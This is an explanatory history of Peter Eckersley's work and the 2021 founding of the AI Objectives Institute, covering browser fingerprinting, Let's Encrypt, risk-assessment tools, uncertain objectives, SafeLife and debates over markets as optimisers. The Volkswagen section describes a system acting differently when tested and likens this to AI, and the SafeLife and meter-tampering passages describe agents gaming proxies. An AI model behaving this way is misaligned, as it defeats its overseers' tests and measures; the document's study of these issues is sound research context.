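# The Founding of the AI Objectives Institute by Peter Eckersley in 2021

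## Eckersley's path from internet privacy to AI, 2006 to 2020

The AI Objectives Institute (AOI) is a nonprofit research organisation that the Australian computer scientist Peter Eckersley co-founded in 2021. On his personal web page, *About Peter Eckersley*, he gave the institute's subject as "artificial intelligence and transformations of capitalism". Its founding idea was that markets and institutions, like AI systems, can pursue the wrong objective. Before co-founding AOI, Eckersley spent twelve years working on internet privacy and security and two as a research director in AI ethics and safety.

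### The Electronic Frontier Foundation, 2006 to 2018

In 2006, Eckersley joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a San Francisco nonprofit that defends civil liberties online, and rose to Chief Computer Scientist before leaving in 2018, according to the Internet Hall of Fame. He advised the foundation's lawyers and activists and built software of his own, according to EFF's staff profile, *Peter Eckersley*. While working there, he finished a doctorate in computer science and law at the University of Melbourne, which dealt partly with the economics of paying authors and artists if the law let people share files freely.

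In January 2010 Eckersley launched Panopticlick, a website that demonstrated a way to track people without storing anything in their browsers. At the time, most concern about online tracking was about cookies, small files that a site stores in a visitor's browser and that the visitor can delete. Panopticlick collected eight of the harmless-looking technical details that browsers send to each site, including the browser version, screen size, time zone, plug-ins and fonts. It joined them into one string, the browser's "fingerprint", and showed the visitor how rare that string was.

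Eckersley's *How Unique Is Your Web Browser?* measured the rarity of browser fingerprints in bits. If a fraction P of all browsers share a fingerprint, seeing it gives −log₂ P bits of information about the visitor, and each bit halves the number of candidates. The average over 470,161 browsers was at least 18.1 bits, so a browser picked at random would at best share its fingerprint with one in 286,777 others. In the sample, 83.6% of browsers had a unique fingerprint. Eckersley conceded that the volunteers cared more about privacy than most people, but their precautions did not help them much. Fingerprints changed often, yet a simple program could link a new one to its predecessor, and 99.1% of its guesses were correct. Some disguises backfired, such as those of 378 browsers that identified themselves as iPhones while running Flash, which iPhones did not support. Because users could do so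 little alone, EFF (2010) published the results with Eckersley's appeal to browser makers to reduce the risk in their own code.

Most web traffic was unencrypted, so anyone along its route could read or alter it, and ordinary users could not see this problem either. HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's protocol, had existed since the 1990s. EFF's SSL Observatory mapped how sites across the internet used it and found widespread vulnerabilities and misconfigurations. HTTPS Everywhere, a free browser extension, helped with sites that had an encrypted version but served the unencrypted one by default. It used a list of rules for these sites to rewrite each request to the secure address before the browser sent it.

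The extension could not help a site that had no encryption. To offer HTTPS, a site needs a certificate, a signed statement from a certificate authority that the site's cryptographic key belongs to its domain name. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019), a paper Eckersley co-wrote, reports that a one-year certificate from the five largest authorities cost an average of $178 in 2015. Administrators often needed more than an hour to install one, and about a fifth of certificates expired before anyone renewed them.

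When a site buys a certificate, the site pays, but much of the benefit goes to visitors, whose traffic strangers can no longer read. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on people who are not party to it. Sites therefore buy too few certificates. This is a market failure, a case in which voluntary trade leaves people worse off than they could have been.

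Let's Encrypt removed the price and the labour together. In 2012 Eckersley and Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan were leading work on a protocol for issuing certificates automatically, while a team at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, was planning a free authority. The two groups merged in May 2013 and set up a nonprofit, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), to run the service. It opened to the public in December 2015 and works as follows:

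1. A program on the site's server, such as EFF's free Certbot, asks Let's Encrypt for a certificate for the domain.
2. Let's Encrypt sends back a challenge, usually a value that the program must publish at a set address on the site. Only someone who controls the domain should be able to do this.
3. Let's Encrypt looks up the value and, if it matches, signs the certificate.
4. The program installs the certificate and repeats the process before it expires, after 90 days.

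The process is automatic at both ends. In 2015 Eckersley and his colleague James Kasten noticed a flaw in the second step. On servers hosting several sites, a check made over HTTPS could reach the wrong site, so one customer might obtain a certificate for another's domain. The team changed the protocol to forbid such checks.

By January 2019 Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names, and it had more certificates in force than all other authorities combined. It issued its billionth certificate in 2020 (ISRG, 2025). In *A Note from our Executive Director*, Aas (2025) wrote that it served 762 million websites. He put the encrypted share of page loads at 39% when the service began and at over 95% in many parts of the world ten years later, but added that Let's Encrypt could not claim all the credit. Certbot is still widely used, reaching nearly 50 million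 domains according to Portnoy and Warren (2026) in *How EFF and Certbot Are Working to Protect Websites*.

The journalist Julia Angwin, who worked with Eckersley on a scorecard for encrypted messaging services, wrote in The Markup after his death in 2022 that he understood that "to solve a problem, you must first diagnose it". His EFF projects support her view. Panopticlick and the SSL Observatory each exposed a hidden problem and measured it. HTTPS Everywhere and Let's Encrypt then changed what happened by default, free of charge, for people who would never have studied the problem. Fingerprinting was harder to fix because browser makers controlled the default.

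### The turn to AI

Eckersley's first AI project at EFF was again about measurement. In 2017 he, Yomna Nasser and others ran the AI progress measurement project, which surveyed the benchmarks researchers use to track what AI systems can do. In February 2018, Brundage, Avin and colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how criminals, states and other attackers might use AI. Eckersley was one of its 26 authors and the only one from EFF.

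Later in 2018 he moved to the Partnership on AI as its first Director of Research. The Partnership is a nonprofit that had more than 80 members at the time, including technology companies, civil society groups and academic laboratories. It brings its members together to work out good practice for AI, but its conclusions are its own and do not bind them. The announcement of his appointment listed translating ethical and safety concerns into mathematical constraints as one of his interests. Angwin explained the move by saying that he was not content to rest on his past achievements.

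### Arrests standing in for crimes

Angwin also had a part in his first large subject there. With a team at ProPublica she had examined the scores that courts in the United States use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date, and had found that they overpredicted future arrests of Black defendants. Meanwhile California had passed a law, S.B. 10, that required courts to use such scores in deciding whom to hold before trial. The Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* followed in April 2019. Angwin called it Eckersley's report. The Partnership credited its staff collectively, with suggestions or text from 30 to 40 member organisations. It set ten minimum requirements:

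1. Training data must measure the thing that the tool claims to predict.
2. Developers must measure and reduce statistical bias.
3. A tool must not merge separate predictions, such as flight and rearrest, into one score.
4. Users must be able to interpret a prediction and how the tool arrives at it.
5. Each prediction must come with an estimate of its uncertainty.
6. Judges, lawyers and clerks must have training in the tools' limits.
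7. Policymakers, and not toolmakers alone, must make the policy choices inside a tool, such as where "high risk" begins.
8. Designs and training data must be open to outside research and criticism.
9. Records must allow a defendant to reproduce a score and contest it.
10. Jurisdictions must evaluate, monitor and audit the tools once they are in use.

The first of these is the hardest to meet. Toolmakers fit their models to arrest records because courts have no record of who committed crimes. But police arrest some groups more often than others for the same conduct. Black Americans are much more likely than white Americans to be arrested for marijuana possession, though both groups use marijuana at similar rates. Even a tool that predicted arrests perfectly would reflect how police behave as well as what defendants do.

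Most of the terms AOI later used apply to this case. An objective function is the quantity an optimising system is built to maximise, which here is accuracy at predicting arrests. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people actually want rather than a flawed stand-in. The public wants to be safe from crime, and arrests are the stand-in. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. Arrest figures are a usable rough gauge of crime until somebody builds a tool to predict them. The tool then scores as accurate for picking up on factors that raise arrests without raising crime, and those factors can keep a person in jail. S.B. 10's makers wanted to replace cash bail with something fairer, but the law might have become a regulatory failure, meaning a rule, tax or subsidy that does unintended harm or fails at its purpose. California's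 voters rejected the law in 2020, before it took effect.

Eckersley told reporters that the current tools were "not suitable for deciding to detain or continue to detain individuals", as quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Law Enforcement Tools Could Be Inaccurate*. Most of the experts the Partnership consulted agreed, but they were divided on whether better tools could ever justify detention without an individual hearing. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that promotes such tools, endorsed the principles in its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019). It still defended validated assessments, arguing that existing practices such as fixed bail schedules were themselves unfair. This is a serious reply, because even a flawed score might be better than a flawed judge's decision. The Partnership answered that the tools should be compared with every other available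 reform, not only with the status quo.

### Why a powerful system should not have one fixed objective

The second requirement raises a different problem, because two ideas of fairness conflict. Developers can equalise false alarms, so that defendants who would not reoffend run the same risk of a high score whatever their race, or they can make a score of 60% mean a 60% chance of reoffending in every group. With criminal justice data they generally cannot do both, and better data would not help.

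Eckersley had been working on a more abstract version of this since his time at EFF. He showed it as a poster at the machine-learning conference NIPS in 2017 and presented it as a paper, *Impossibility and Uncertainty theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019), at the SafeAI workshop in 2019. The paper's full title ends with "(or why your AGI should not have a utility function)". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and "utility function" is another name for an objective function.

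The argument starts from population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. An objective function gives every outcome a number, and numbers cannot run in a circle: if B scores above A and C above B, then C scores above A. Moral judgements can run in a circle. The philosopher Derek Parfit's example goes like this:

1. Outcome A is a population of people with excellent lives. Add a second group whose lives are less good but well worth living, and harm nobody. The new outcome, A+, seems no worse than A.
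2. Now level everyone in A+ to the same standard, slightly above the old average. This outcome, B, seems better than A+, since it is more equal and has more welfare in total. So B is better than A.
3. Repeat the two steps many times. The end is Z, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, and by the same reasoning Z is better than A.
4. Almost everyone judges that A is better than Z.

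The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no ranking of all possible populations can satisfy even a much weaker set of conditions. One of his conditions is that it should never be better to add people with miserable lives than to add people with good ones. Another is that an equal population should not rank below an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare. Any fixed objective function that covers such choices must therefore violate at least one strong moral intuition, and a system that maximises the function will act against that intuition. Eckersley concluded that machine-learning systems that make high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have objective functions in the strict mathematical sense, and that the same applies to rigidly rule-bound bureaucracies.

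Eckersley (2018) proposed uncertain objectives instead, in two forms. The first is a partial order, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. At least two links of the circle must stay open, because if only one is open, the remaining links together imply the reverse of it. The second form spreads probability over many complete rankings. Every complete ranking breaks at least one link, so the probabilities that each link breaks must add up to at least 1. In a circle of n links, at least one link must therefore break with probability 1/n or more, which is 25% for a circle of four judgements. Eckersley turned the impossibility theorems into lower bounds on how much uncertainty a consistent system must have. He closed with two conjectures about how uncertainty in objectives relates to severe unintended consequences from AI.

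The scope of this argument is debatable, since few AI systems choose between populations of different sizes, and some philosophers accept Z and keep their formula. A more awkward problem is that a system uncertain about its objective must still act. If it scores each candidate objective, weights the scores by probability and maximises the sum, that sum is again a fixed objective function. The remedy works only if uncertainty changes what the system does, for instance by making it hand the decision to a person.

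### SafeLife

Eckersley then worked with Carroll Wainwright, a colleague at the Partnership, to build a test environment for other researchers' AI systems. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) addressed side effects, which are the damage an AI agent does to things that its objective leaves out. SafeLife is a game on a grid, and its physics come from the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. Each cell is alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. These rules produce patterns that sit still, oscillate or spread, and a small disturbance can travel a long way.

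The agent earns three points for each living cell it creates in a blue goal area and one for each red cell it removes. Green patterns, which are often fragile and close to the goals, are not part of its reward, much as the visitor's privacy was not part of the sale of a certificate. The test is whether an agent can learn to leave them alone without being told to.

To score the damage, Wainwright and Eckersley ran each board twice, with and without the agent. They let both versions run for 1,000 more steps, averaged how often each cell was alive, and computed the least work needed to turn one average pattern into the other. This "earth mover distance" is zero for a perfectly safe agent, small if a pattern has moved slightly, and large if a pattern has vanished.

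On still boards, agents trained only for reward achieved 76% of the possible score in removal tasks but did 27% of the possible damage to green patterns; in creation tasks, the figures were 48% and 35%. Damage fell by a third to a half early in training, as the agents stopped acting haphazardly, but did not fall further as they became more skilled. Wainwright and Eckersley then penalized agents for every cell that differed from its starting state. A moderate penalty reduced damage in the removal task to 19% and performance to 70%. Higher penalties made agents so cautious that they often failed to finish.

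The penalty used change from the board's opening position as a proxy for harm, which backfired on boards with cells that randomly create new life. In the removal task, even a mild penalty raised the disruption of the naturally changing patterns from 9% to 91%, because the agent destroyed new growth to restore the opening position.

SafeLife's makers described it as a benchmark, and unlike Let's Encrypt, it did not offer a solution to the problem it addressed. Other researchers soon adopted it. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) used it to test a subtler penalty, which encourages an agent to preserve its ability to pursue an unrelated extra goal. Agents trained with this penalty avoided many side effects with a modest loss in performance.

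Eckersley left the Partnership in 2020. During the COVID-19 pandemic he convened stop-covid.tech, a group that advised projects on privacy-preserving contact tracing. He was also a visiting senior fellow at OpenAI.

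## The launch in August 2021 and what the institute said it was for

Eckersley presented AOI to the public in a post called "Introducing the AI Objectives Institute". Rohin Shah, a researcher at the AI laboratory DeepMind, summarised it among the news in issue 160 of the Alignment Newsletter, his digest of alignment research. The audio edition of that issue came out on 13 August 2021, according to My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, so the post was online by then and probably not much earlier. AOI also had a website and a recording of a kick-off call.

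Shah introduced the institute by noting that people had for years described corporations and capitalism as a superintelligence (an intelligence far beyond any one human's) that humanity had so far failed to align. Two science-fiction writers helped spread the comparison in December 2017. Ted Chiang argued in an essay that Silicon Valley's own companies behaved much like the AI that Silicon Valley feared, which would pursue its goal regardless of the harm to everyone else. Charles Stross told a hackers' congress in Leipzig that corporations were old, slow AIs. Both used the comparison mainly to criticise companies, while AOI proposed to use it for research.

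### A plan in three parts

In Shah's summary, AOI would carry insights between the two fields in three ways:

1. Examine how the problems that people fear from AI are already occurring under capitalism.
2. Use tools and ideas from AI safety to improve capitalism.
3. Use lessons from capitalism to help build AI that is safely aligned.

Shah gave no examples of AOI's own, but it is easy to supply an illustration for each.

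One fear about AI is that a system will behave well while people are testing it and differently afterwards. Volkswagen built diesel cars that did this. Their software recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. On the road, some cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit. Regulators wanted clean air but measured test results, so the company optimised the test results. It sold such cars in the United States from the 2009 model year, and the deception was discovered only after researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions from cars driving on ordinary roads. The case suggests that an AI system should find it hard to tell a test apart from normal use.

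Eckersley's work on uncertain objectives could apply to improving capitalism, for example through executive pay. A company that pays its chief executive according to the share price has set a single fixed objective. Suppose the board instead named two measures, the share price and the accident rate, without specifying how to weigh one against the other. Closing the safety department might raise both the share price and the accident rate. Neither closing it nor keeping it would then rank above the other, and the chief executive would have to bring the decision to the board. Eckersley had proposed this kind of partial order for machines, with people deciding whenever the order does not rank the options.

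Contracts could offer a lesson in the other direction, from capitalism to AI. No contract covers everything, so people also rely on law, custom and reputation. These keep a builder who is extending a kitchen from taking bricks from the neighbour's wall, even though the contract never mentions the wall. The agents in SafeLife had no such constraints, so they wrecked green patterns that their reward left out. Designers who accept that every objective will be incomplete might spend less effort listing what a system must not damage, and more on giving it some equivalent of law and custom. Some AI researchers had explored this parallel before AOI existed.

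The three parts of the plan depend on the comparison to different degrees. Looking for AI's problems in the economy requires only a loose resemblance, since a case like Volkswagen's is worth knowing about even if companies and AI systems differ in most other ways. Borrowing a remedy requires a closer one, because the remedy has to work for the same reason in both places. Custom restrains the builder partly because the builder can feel shame, and employees of a bad company can refuse an order or talk to a journalist, but an AI system may have no equivalent of either.

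### The argument that markets have objectives

Eckersley set out the reasoning behind the plan most clearly in an online reply to a critic. He thought that AOI's first public communications had probably put too much weight on it, which suggests how prominent it was at the launch. It has three steps:

1. Markets systematically optimise for something.
2. Some of the bad outcomes they produce occur because that objective lacks components that people care about.
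3. One can therefore ask, for each missing component, whether to add it and how.

The first step is the strangest because, as critics soon pointed out, nobody ever wrote an objective function for a market. Economics textbooks do contain one, though. Suppose a buyer values a good at *v* and a seller can make it for *c*. If *v* is larger than *c*, some price between the two leaves both better off, so they trade and share a gain of *v* − *c*. In an ideally competitive market, such trades continue until no more are worth making, and the total gain is then as large as possible. No trader aims at this total or even knows it. It is the market's objective only in the sense that one can predict which trades will happen by maximising it.

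The sum covers only buyers and sellers. If a trade also does harm *h* to outsiders, its value to everyone is *v* − *c* − *h*, but the traders still decide by *v* − *c*, which leaves out the externality, *h*.

For example, suppose a factory brings its owners and customers a gain of 100, but its smoke does 150 of harm to people living nearby, for a net loss of 50. The factory keeps running because that harm doesn't affect the decision to keep it open. If the government charges the owners 150 for the smoke, running the factory leaves owners and customers with 100 − 150 = −50, so it closes and the net loss ends.

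Any charge above 100 would have closed this factory, but a charge of 150 equals the harm, so the factory's net result becomes the same as the net result for everyone combined. That charge therefore also works for other factories that do the same damage. One that gains 200 would pay 150, keep 50 and stay open, as it should.

The English economist Arthur Pigou proposed charges of this kind in 1920. Eckersley's contribution was to treat the tax as one of several ways to repair an objective, which he wanted to study as a computer scientist would. He also mentioned subsidies, regulation, product labels, and the environmental and social targets that investors set for companies. A ban would close the invented factory without anyone having to collect a charge. A subsidy of more than 100 for shutting down would also close it, but at taxpayers' expense. Investors with environmental targets could close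 it by refusing it money, provided that no other investor stepped in. With a label, customers would learn about the smoke, but the factory would close only if they minded enough to cut what they would pay by more than 100 in total. Let's Encrypt is another such repair, since it dealt with a benefit to outsiders by making the certificate free.

Eckersley called this "an algorithmic approach to whether and how to add those missing incentives", and stressed that it did not mean dismantling markets or capitalism. He did not define the phrase in his reply, but it could involve something like SafeLife's comparison of boards with and without the agent. Economists evaluate policies in a similar way when they can find a comparable region without the policy. They can rarely rerun the economy a thousand times from the same starting position, though, so simulation might help.

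Eckersley limited the argument to some types of bad market outcomes, and monopoly shows why that limit is needed. A monopolist that holds back supply to raise the price prevents some trades in which *v* exceeds *c*. The market then falls short of its own objective, and adding a term for outsiders would not help. In AI terms, the monopoly is more like a system that does its task badly than one given the wrong task.

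Inequality is harder to deal with than the smoke. The value *v* is the amount a buyer is willing and able to pay, so a rich person's mild wish can outweigh a poor person's urgent need. Almost everybody accepts that the neighbours' lungs should count for something. With inequality, no term is missing from the sum, but many people would object to its weights, and they would not agree on better ones. Eckersley allowed for this disagreement by distinguishing outcomes that are bad from those that are "bad on some people's preferences".

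### Two kinds of failure

Eckersley thought that AOI had at first said too little about the harm interventions can do. Taxes, rules and labels are themselves attempts to use a measure to steer an optimising system, so they are subject to Goodhart's law, and he regarded their failures as deeply analogous to failures of AI safety. He said AOI's goal was to reduce the rates of both market failure and regulatory failure.

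This goal came with Eckersley's theory that people on the left and the right disagree partly because they have different Bayesian priors, the probabilities they assign before looking at the evidence in a particular case. When something goes wrong, one person first guesses that a market optimised for the wrong thing, while another guesses that a bureaucracy interfered.

Such a disagreement can persist even when both people see the same evidence. Suppose a city has a housing shortage caused by either the market or regulation. Ann starts at odds of 4 to 1 that the market is at fault, and Bob at 4 to 1 that regulation is. Both then read a study whose result is twice as likely if regulation is to blame. By Bayes' rule, each doubles the odds that regulation is at fault, so Ann moves to 2 to 1 for the market and Bob to 8 to 1 for regulation. Both have reasoned correctly and moved in the same direction,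 but they still disagree about the cause.

If Eckersley was right about priors, the remedy is to count more accurately how often each kind of failure occurs, since Ann and Bob cannot both be right about the general rate. He had done something similar at EFF, where he measured browser fingerprints before anyone argued about what to do with them. Failures of markets and governments are much harder to count because, while people can agree on whether two browsers have the same fingerprint, one economist may list a rule as a regulatory failure and another may consider it a success because they value its purpose more highly.

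### "Better goals" and "transformations of capitalism"

AOI's shorter descriptions of itself from this period give different impressions. Naked Security (2022), a news site run by the security company Sophos, quoted a passage in its obituary of Eckersley in which AOI said that people often pay more attention to how they will achieve their goals than to what the goals should be. The passage ends with "our goal is better goals". Eckersley's homepage instead described AOI's subject as AI and "transformations of capitalism".

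The slogan about better goals is hard to object to, but a school or a city council could use it equally well. Naked Security took it to mean picking the right social and economic problems to solve with AI. That reading is reasonable, but it leaves out the most distinctive part of the launch plan, the idea that the economy is itself a system whose objective may be wrong. The homepage phrase does mention the economy, but it sounds like a political programme, and a reader who knew only that phrase would be unlikely to guess that a central example of such a transformation could be a tax on smoke. Reducing the rates of market and regulatory failure is the most exact of the three formulations, because one could at least try to find out whether AOI had succeeded.

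None of them settles who decides which goals are better. Eckersley said that AOI, as an organisation, was trying not to take strong views on what goals society should pursue, but that it might, carefully, take positions on how society should choose its economic goals. These two questions overlap, because the method of choosing affects which goals are chosen. A vote gives everyone the same weight, while a market gives more weight to people with more money, so anyone who prefers one method to the other has already taken a side on some of the goals.

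### What the obituaries got wrong

Eckersley died on 2 September 2022, and several obituaries misstated AOI's purpose. The confusion began at EFF, where Cindy Cohn (2022) wrote in *Honoring Peter Eckersley, Who Made the Internet a Safer Place for Everyone* that he left EFF in 2018 to study and call attention to malicious uses of AI. In the next sentence she described AOI as a collaboration between major technology companies, civil society and academia.

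That is a description of the Partnership on AI, where he worked between EFF and AOI. Stanford Law School published an earlier biography of Eckersley for a symposium, and it describes the Partnership in almost the same words as Cohn's sentence, including the aim "to ensure that AI is designed and used to benefit humanity". Cohn's obituary of Eckersley does not mention the Partnership. Most likely somebody at EFF worked from an old biography and applied its description of the Partnership to AOI by mistake.

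EFF's staff page combined Cohn's two sentences, making it seem that Eckersley left in 2018 and founded AOI then to study malicious uses of AI. Both the date and the purpose are wrong. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, dates the founding to 2021. *Internet Security & Encryption Pioneer Peter Eckersley Passes at 43*, in the trade publication Dark Reading, was even less accurate, describing AOI as a firm he had founded to monitor such misuse of AI. AOI was a nonprofit, and Eckersley described himself as one of its co-founders.

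Eckersley was interested in malicious use and contributed to the 2018 report on it, but AOI took up nearly the opposite problem. In malicious use, somebody wants to do harm and AI makes it easier. AOI was concerned with harm that nobody intends, like the smoke from the hypothetical factory.

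## The first collaborators, grant and objections, 2021 to 2022

### The founders and the working groups

Eckersley described himself as a co-founder of AOI and its Chief Scientist, so at least one other person founded it with him. Brittney Gallagher also helped lead the institute, but it is unclear in what role, or whether Gallagher was a co-founder. It is equally unclear who spoke at the kick-off call and who did the first research.

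Eckersley told a critic that "as a group" AOI's members were looking for input from people whose politics differed from theirs. In a 2023 post about its research, the institute mentioned working groups that combined its own researchers with affiliated ones. Its profile on the donation site Every.org, *Ai Objectives Institute*, lists academics, scientists and economists among the working groups' members. Both descriptions date from after Eckersley's death, so they are weak evidence about who took part in 2021.

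### A grant of $485,000

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grants to projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects. In its second round of 2021, it recommended that Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, give AOI $485,000 for general support, which AOI could spend on any of its work. This was a large grant for an institute that had announced itself only that summer. SFF's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists about $9.6 million for 17 organisations, of which AOI's share was about 5%. It also lists $591,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI and $130,000 for AI Safety Camp. SFF warned that some grants on the list might fall through for practical reasons, but one of its advisers later described AOI as funded.

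AOI could not have taken the money by itself. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF org funding application for 2021-H2* (2021), due on 23 August, required each applicant to have charitable status or a host charity, which is a registered charity that receives donations for a project without charitable status of its own. SFF explained that without either, a grant would be difficult to make and the application would probably fail. According to the Every.org profile, AOI received its own nonprofit status only in 2024. The Foresight Institute therefore served as its host.

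The form asked for the host's tax number and proof of its status, and asked whether it had already agreed to administer the grant. AOI and Foresight had therefore probably reached an agreement by about the end of August. Applicants also had to explain in one to three sentences how they would improve humanity's prospects of survival, supply a one-page budget for at least a year, and acknowledge that SFF might offer considerably more or less than they requested. The $485,000 may therefore differ from the amount AOI requested.

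### How one enthusiast can be enough

SFF sets its grant amounts with the S-process, which combines the valuations of several recommenders. In this round, six recommenders advised three funders. For each applicant, every recommender drew up a marginal value function, which gives the value of one more dollar at each level of funding. That value usually falls as the applicant gets more money, because the most useful spending comes first. The funders drew up similar functions showing how much they valued deferring to each recommender. Software then used all these functions to simulate many ways of delegating the money.

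A simplified example shows why this differs from a vote. Suppose a funder lets two recommenders, Carla and Dev, each direct $100,000, and two institutes apply, one controversial and one safe.

- Carla values each of the first $60,000 for the controversial institute at 10 points per dollar, and any further money for it at 2. She values money for the safe institute at 4. She gives $60,000 to the controversial institute and $40,000 to the safe one.
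- Dev thinks that the controversial institute does harm and values money for it at −10. He also values the safe institute at 4, and gives it his whole $100,000.

The controversial institute receives $60,000. If the funder had averaged the two opinions, that institute would have scored 0 to the safe institute's 4 and received nothing. Dev's −10 has the same effect as a 0, because he can only withhold his own share.

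An opponent had somewhat more influence in the real process than Dev has, because recommenders discussed the applicants and revised their numbers during the round, and the funders could adjust the results at the end. But SFF deliberately favoured projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund", and it cautioned that the list did not represent the group's average opinion. A grant to AOI therefore shows that somebody with influence over Tallinn's money thought highly of it. The announcement does not link any grant to a particular recommender, and three of the six stayed anonymous.

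This design suits projects that divide opinion, since averaging recommenders' opinions tends to favour projects that nobody objects to. It also leaves some recommenders associated with grants they dislike. SFF later gave them a way to register their disagreement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*, from the following round, included controversial grants that some recommenders wished to disendorse publicly.

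### Mowshowitz and the political agenda

The disagreement over AOI became public because SFF let recommenders publish their own views of a round. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the three who had agreed to be named, did so at great length in *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss the risks of AI. He was harsh about several kinds of applicant and considered AOI actively harmful. He deliberately did not link to its website because he believed that charities depend on attention and that even a hostile link gives them some. He added that he would not have mentioned AOI at all if it had not received money.

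One reader, who had needed several minutes to find out what AOI was, also had a low opinion of the grant but could not see why it would do harm. Mowshowitz replied that AOI wanted to bring AI "under democratic control" and then use it to enforce a political agenda. He disliked the agenda, but he also thought nobody should try this with any agenda, because it makes AI something for political factions to fight over. The reader then recalled that one of AOI's webpages did contain the words "through democratic consultation", though they had not seemed important. Consultation is much weaker than control, and Mowshowitz may have had another passage in mind.

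Eckersley joined the discussion under the username pde. He introduced himself as a co-founder and said AOI had probably explained itself badly. He said the group was trying hard to avoid a political agenda of its own, conceded that Mowshowitz might have "deep and reasonable criticisms", and offered to talk.

Another commenter, Quinn, thought the vocabulary might be the problem. Quinn wrote that when somebody says capitalism could be better, people worry that the speaker is hiding a more radical programme. Quinn had not had that impression of AOI but could see how others might. *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, had also argued that capitalism falls short, and nobody suspected it of a communist agenda. Quinn guessed that its academic economic language had reassured people.

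Eckersley used much the same language in his other comment, where he set out the argument about markets and conceded that AOI had probably overemphasized it.

Mowshowitz was willing to have a call and accepted that communication might have been poor, but he expected to disagree with AOI about more than politics. He wrote that if AOI had no political agenda, its communications were "highly misleading", because they seemed clearly to indicate one.

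The two men were closer on this last point than they sound, since Eckersley had already admitted that the first statements gave the wrong emphasis. Mowshowitz's other complaint went unanswered. People with favourite policies can fight over a tool even if the group that built it has none, so AOI's neutrality, however sincere, did not resolve the complaint. Whether the complaint applies depends on whether AOI meant AI systems to carry out whatever goals a consultation produced, a question that did not come up in the LessWrong exchange. A tax on smoke or a study of how often regulation fails needs no such system, so the complaint does not apply if AOI planned only work of that kind.

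### The factory's meter

Eckersley warned that interventions in markets can backfire through Goodhart's law. His warning applies to the factory from the launch argument, which produces a gain of 100 and harm of 150, and which a charge of 150 closes.

That assumes the government knows how much smoke there is. In practice it has to install a meter in the chimney and charge for what the meter records. Now suppose that for 20 the owners can tamper with the meter so that it reads zero. They have three options:

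| What the owners do | Left for owners and customers | Harm to neighbours | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pay the charge | −50 | 150 | −50 |
| Close the factory | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper with the meter | 80 | 150 | −70 |

(When the owners pay, the total includes the 150 that the government collects.) Tampering with the meter leaves the owners with the most, so they tamper. The neighbours breathe the same smoke as before, and the total loss has grown from 50 to 70 because the charge led the owners to spend 20 on tampering.

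A filter might not solve the problem. If the owners could stop the smoke completely for 60, they would keep 40 and the neighbours would suffer no harm, so the total would be 40, the best result so far. But the owners would still prefer the 80 they get from tampering, because the charge depends on the reading and fraud is the cheapest way to lower it. SafeLife's agents similarly destroyed new growth because their penalty counted any change to the board as damage.

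The charge may still be worth having. Suppose there are many such factories without filters, and only some can tamper. Each honest factory that closes saves 50, and each dishonest one wastes an extra 20, so the charge does good on balance as long as fewer than five in seven tamper. Eckersley's talk of the rates of market and regulatory failure was therefore more than diplomacy, because two people who care equally about the neighbours should disagree about this charge if one expects more than five in seven owners to cheat and the other expects fewer.

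The rate can also change. If inspectors catch one tamperer in four, a fine of more than 320 makes tampering unprofitable on average, because the expected fine exceeds the 80 gained. But inspectors cost money, and their reports are another measure that an owner can try to corrupt.

### Does a market have an objective?

Wei Dai, a computer scientist whose proposal for digital money preceded Bitcoin, objected to the launch argument. He wrote in reply to Eckersley that markets are unlike AI because a market's "source code" has no place where anyone can set an objective function. In his view, a market is just people trading voluntarily in pursuit of their own interests, and bad outcomes occur when something about their strategic situation keeps them from reaching Pareto efficiency, where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

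The factory fits his description well. Its smoke does the neighbours 150 worth of harm and it earns only 100, so they could pay the owners and customers 120 to give it up. If there are 150 neighbours who each suffer harm of 1, each would pay 0.80 and be 0.20 better off, and the owners and customers would be 20 better off in total. These gains add up to 50, which equals the net loss the factory causes.

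But the deal is likely to collapse. A neighbour who refuses to pay saves 0.80, and the others' 119.20 is still enough to close the factory. Every neighbour can reason this way, and if they all do, nobody pays and the smoke continues.

Eckersley would say that the market's objective leaves out the harm to the neighbours, and Dai would say that the neighbours cannot organise a bargain. They would agree about the size of the loss, but their descriptions suggest different remedies. Eckersley's suggests adding the missing term, as a tax does, while Dai's suggests removing whatever blocked the bargain, perhaps with a residents' association that can make all its members pay, or with a legal right to clean air that the factory would have to buy from the neighbours. Eckersley's list of interventions, which ran from taxes to product labels, included nothing designed to help outsiders bargain. Dai's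 objection therefore shows that the idea of a missing component can narrow the search for remedies, though it does not refute the idea, at least for externalities.

Dai is also right about the source code. SafeLife's designers could add a penalty directly to their agents' reward, whereas a government that taxes smoke changes the circumstances of people who keep their own aims and may respond by tampering with a meter. The difference is smaller for AI systems that learn, because their designers choose the training objective but cannot be sure that the finished system pursues it.

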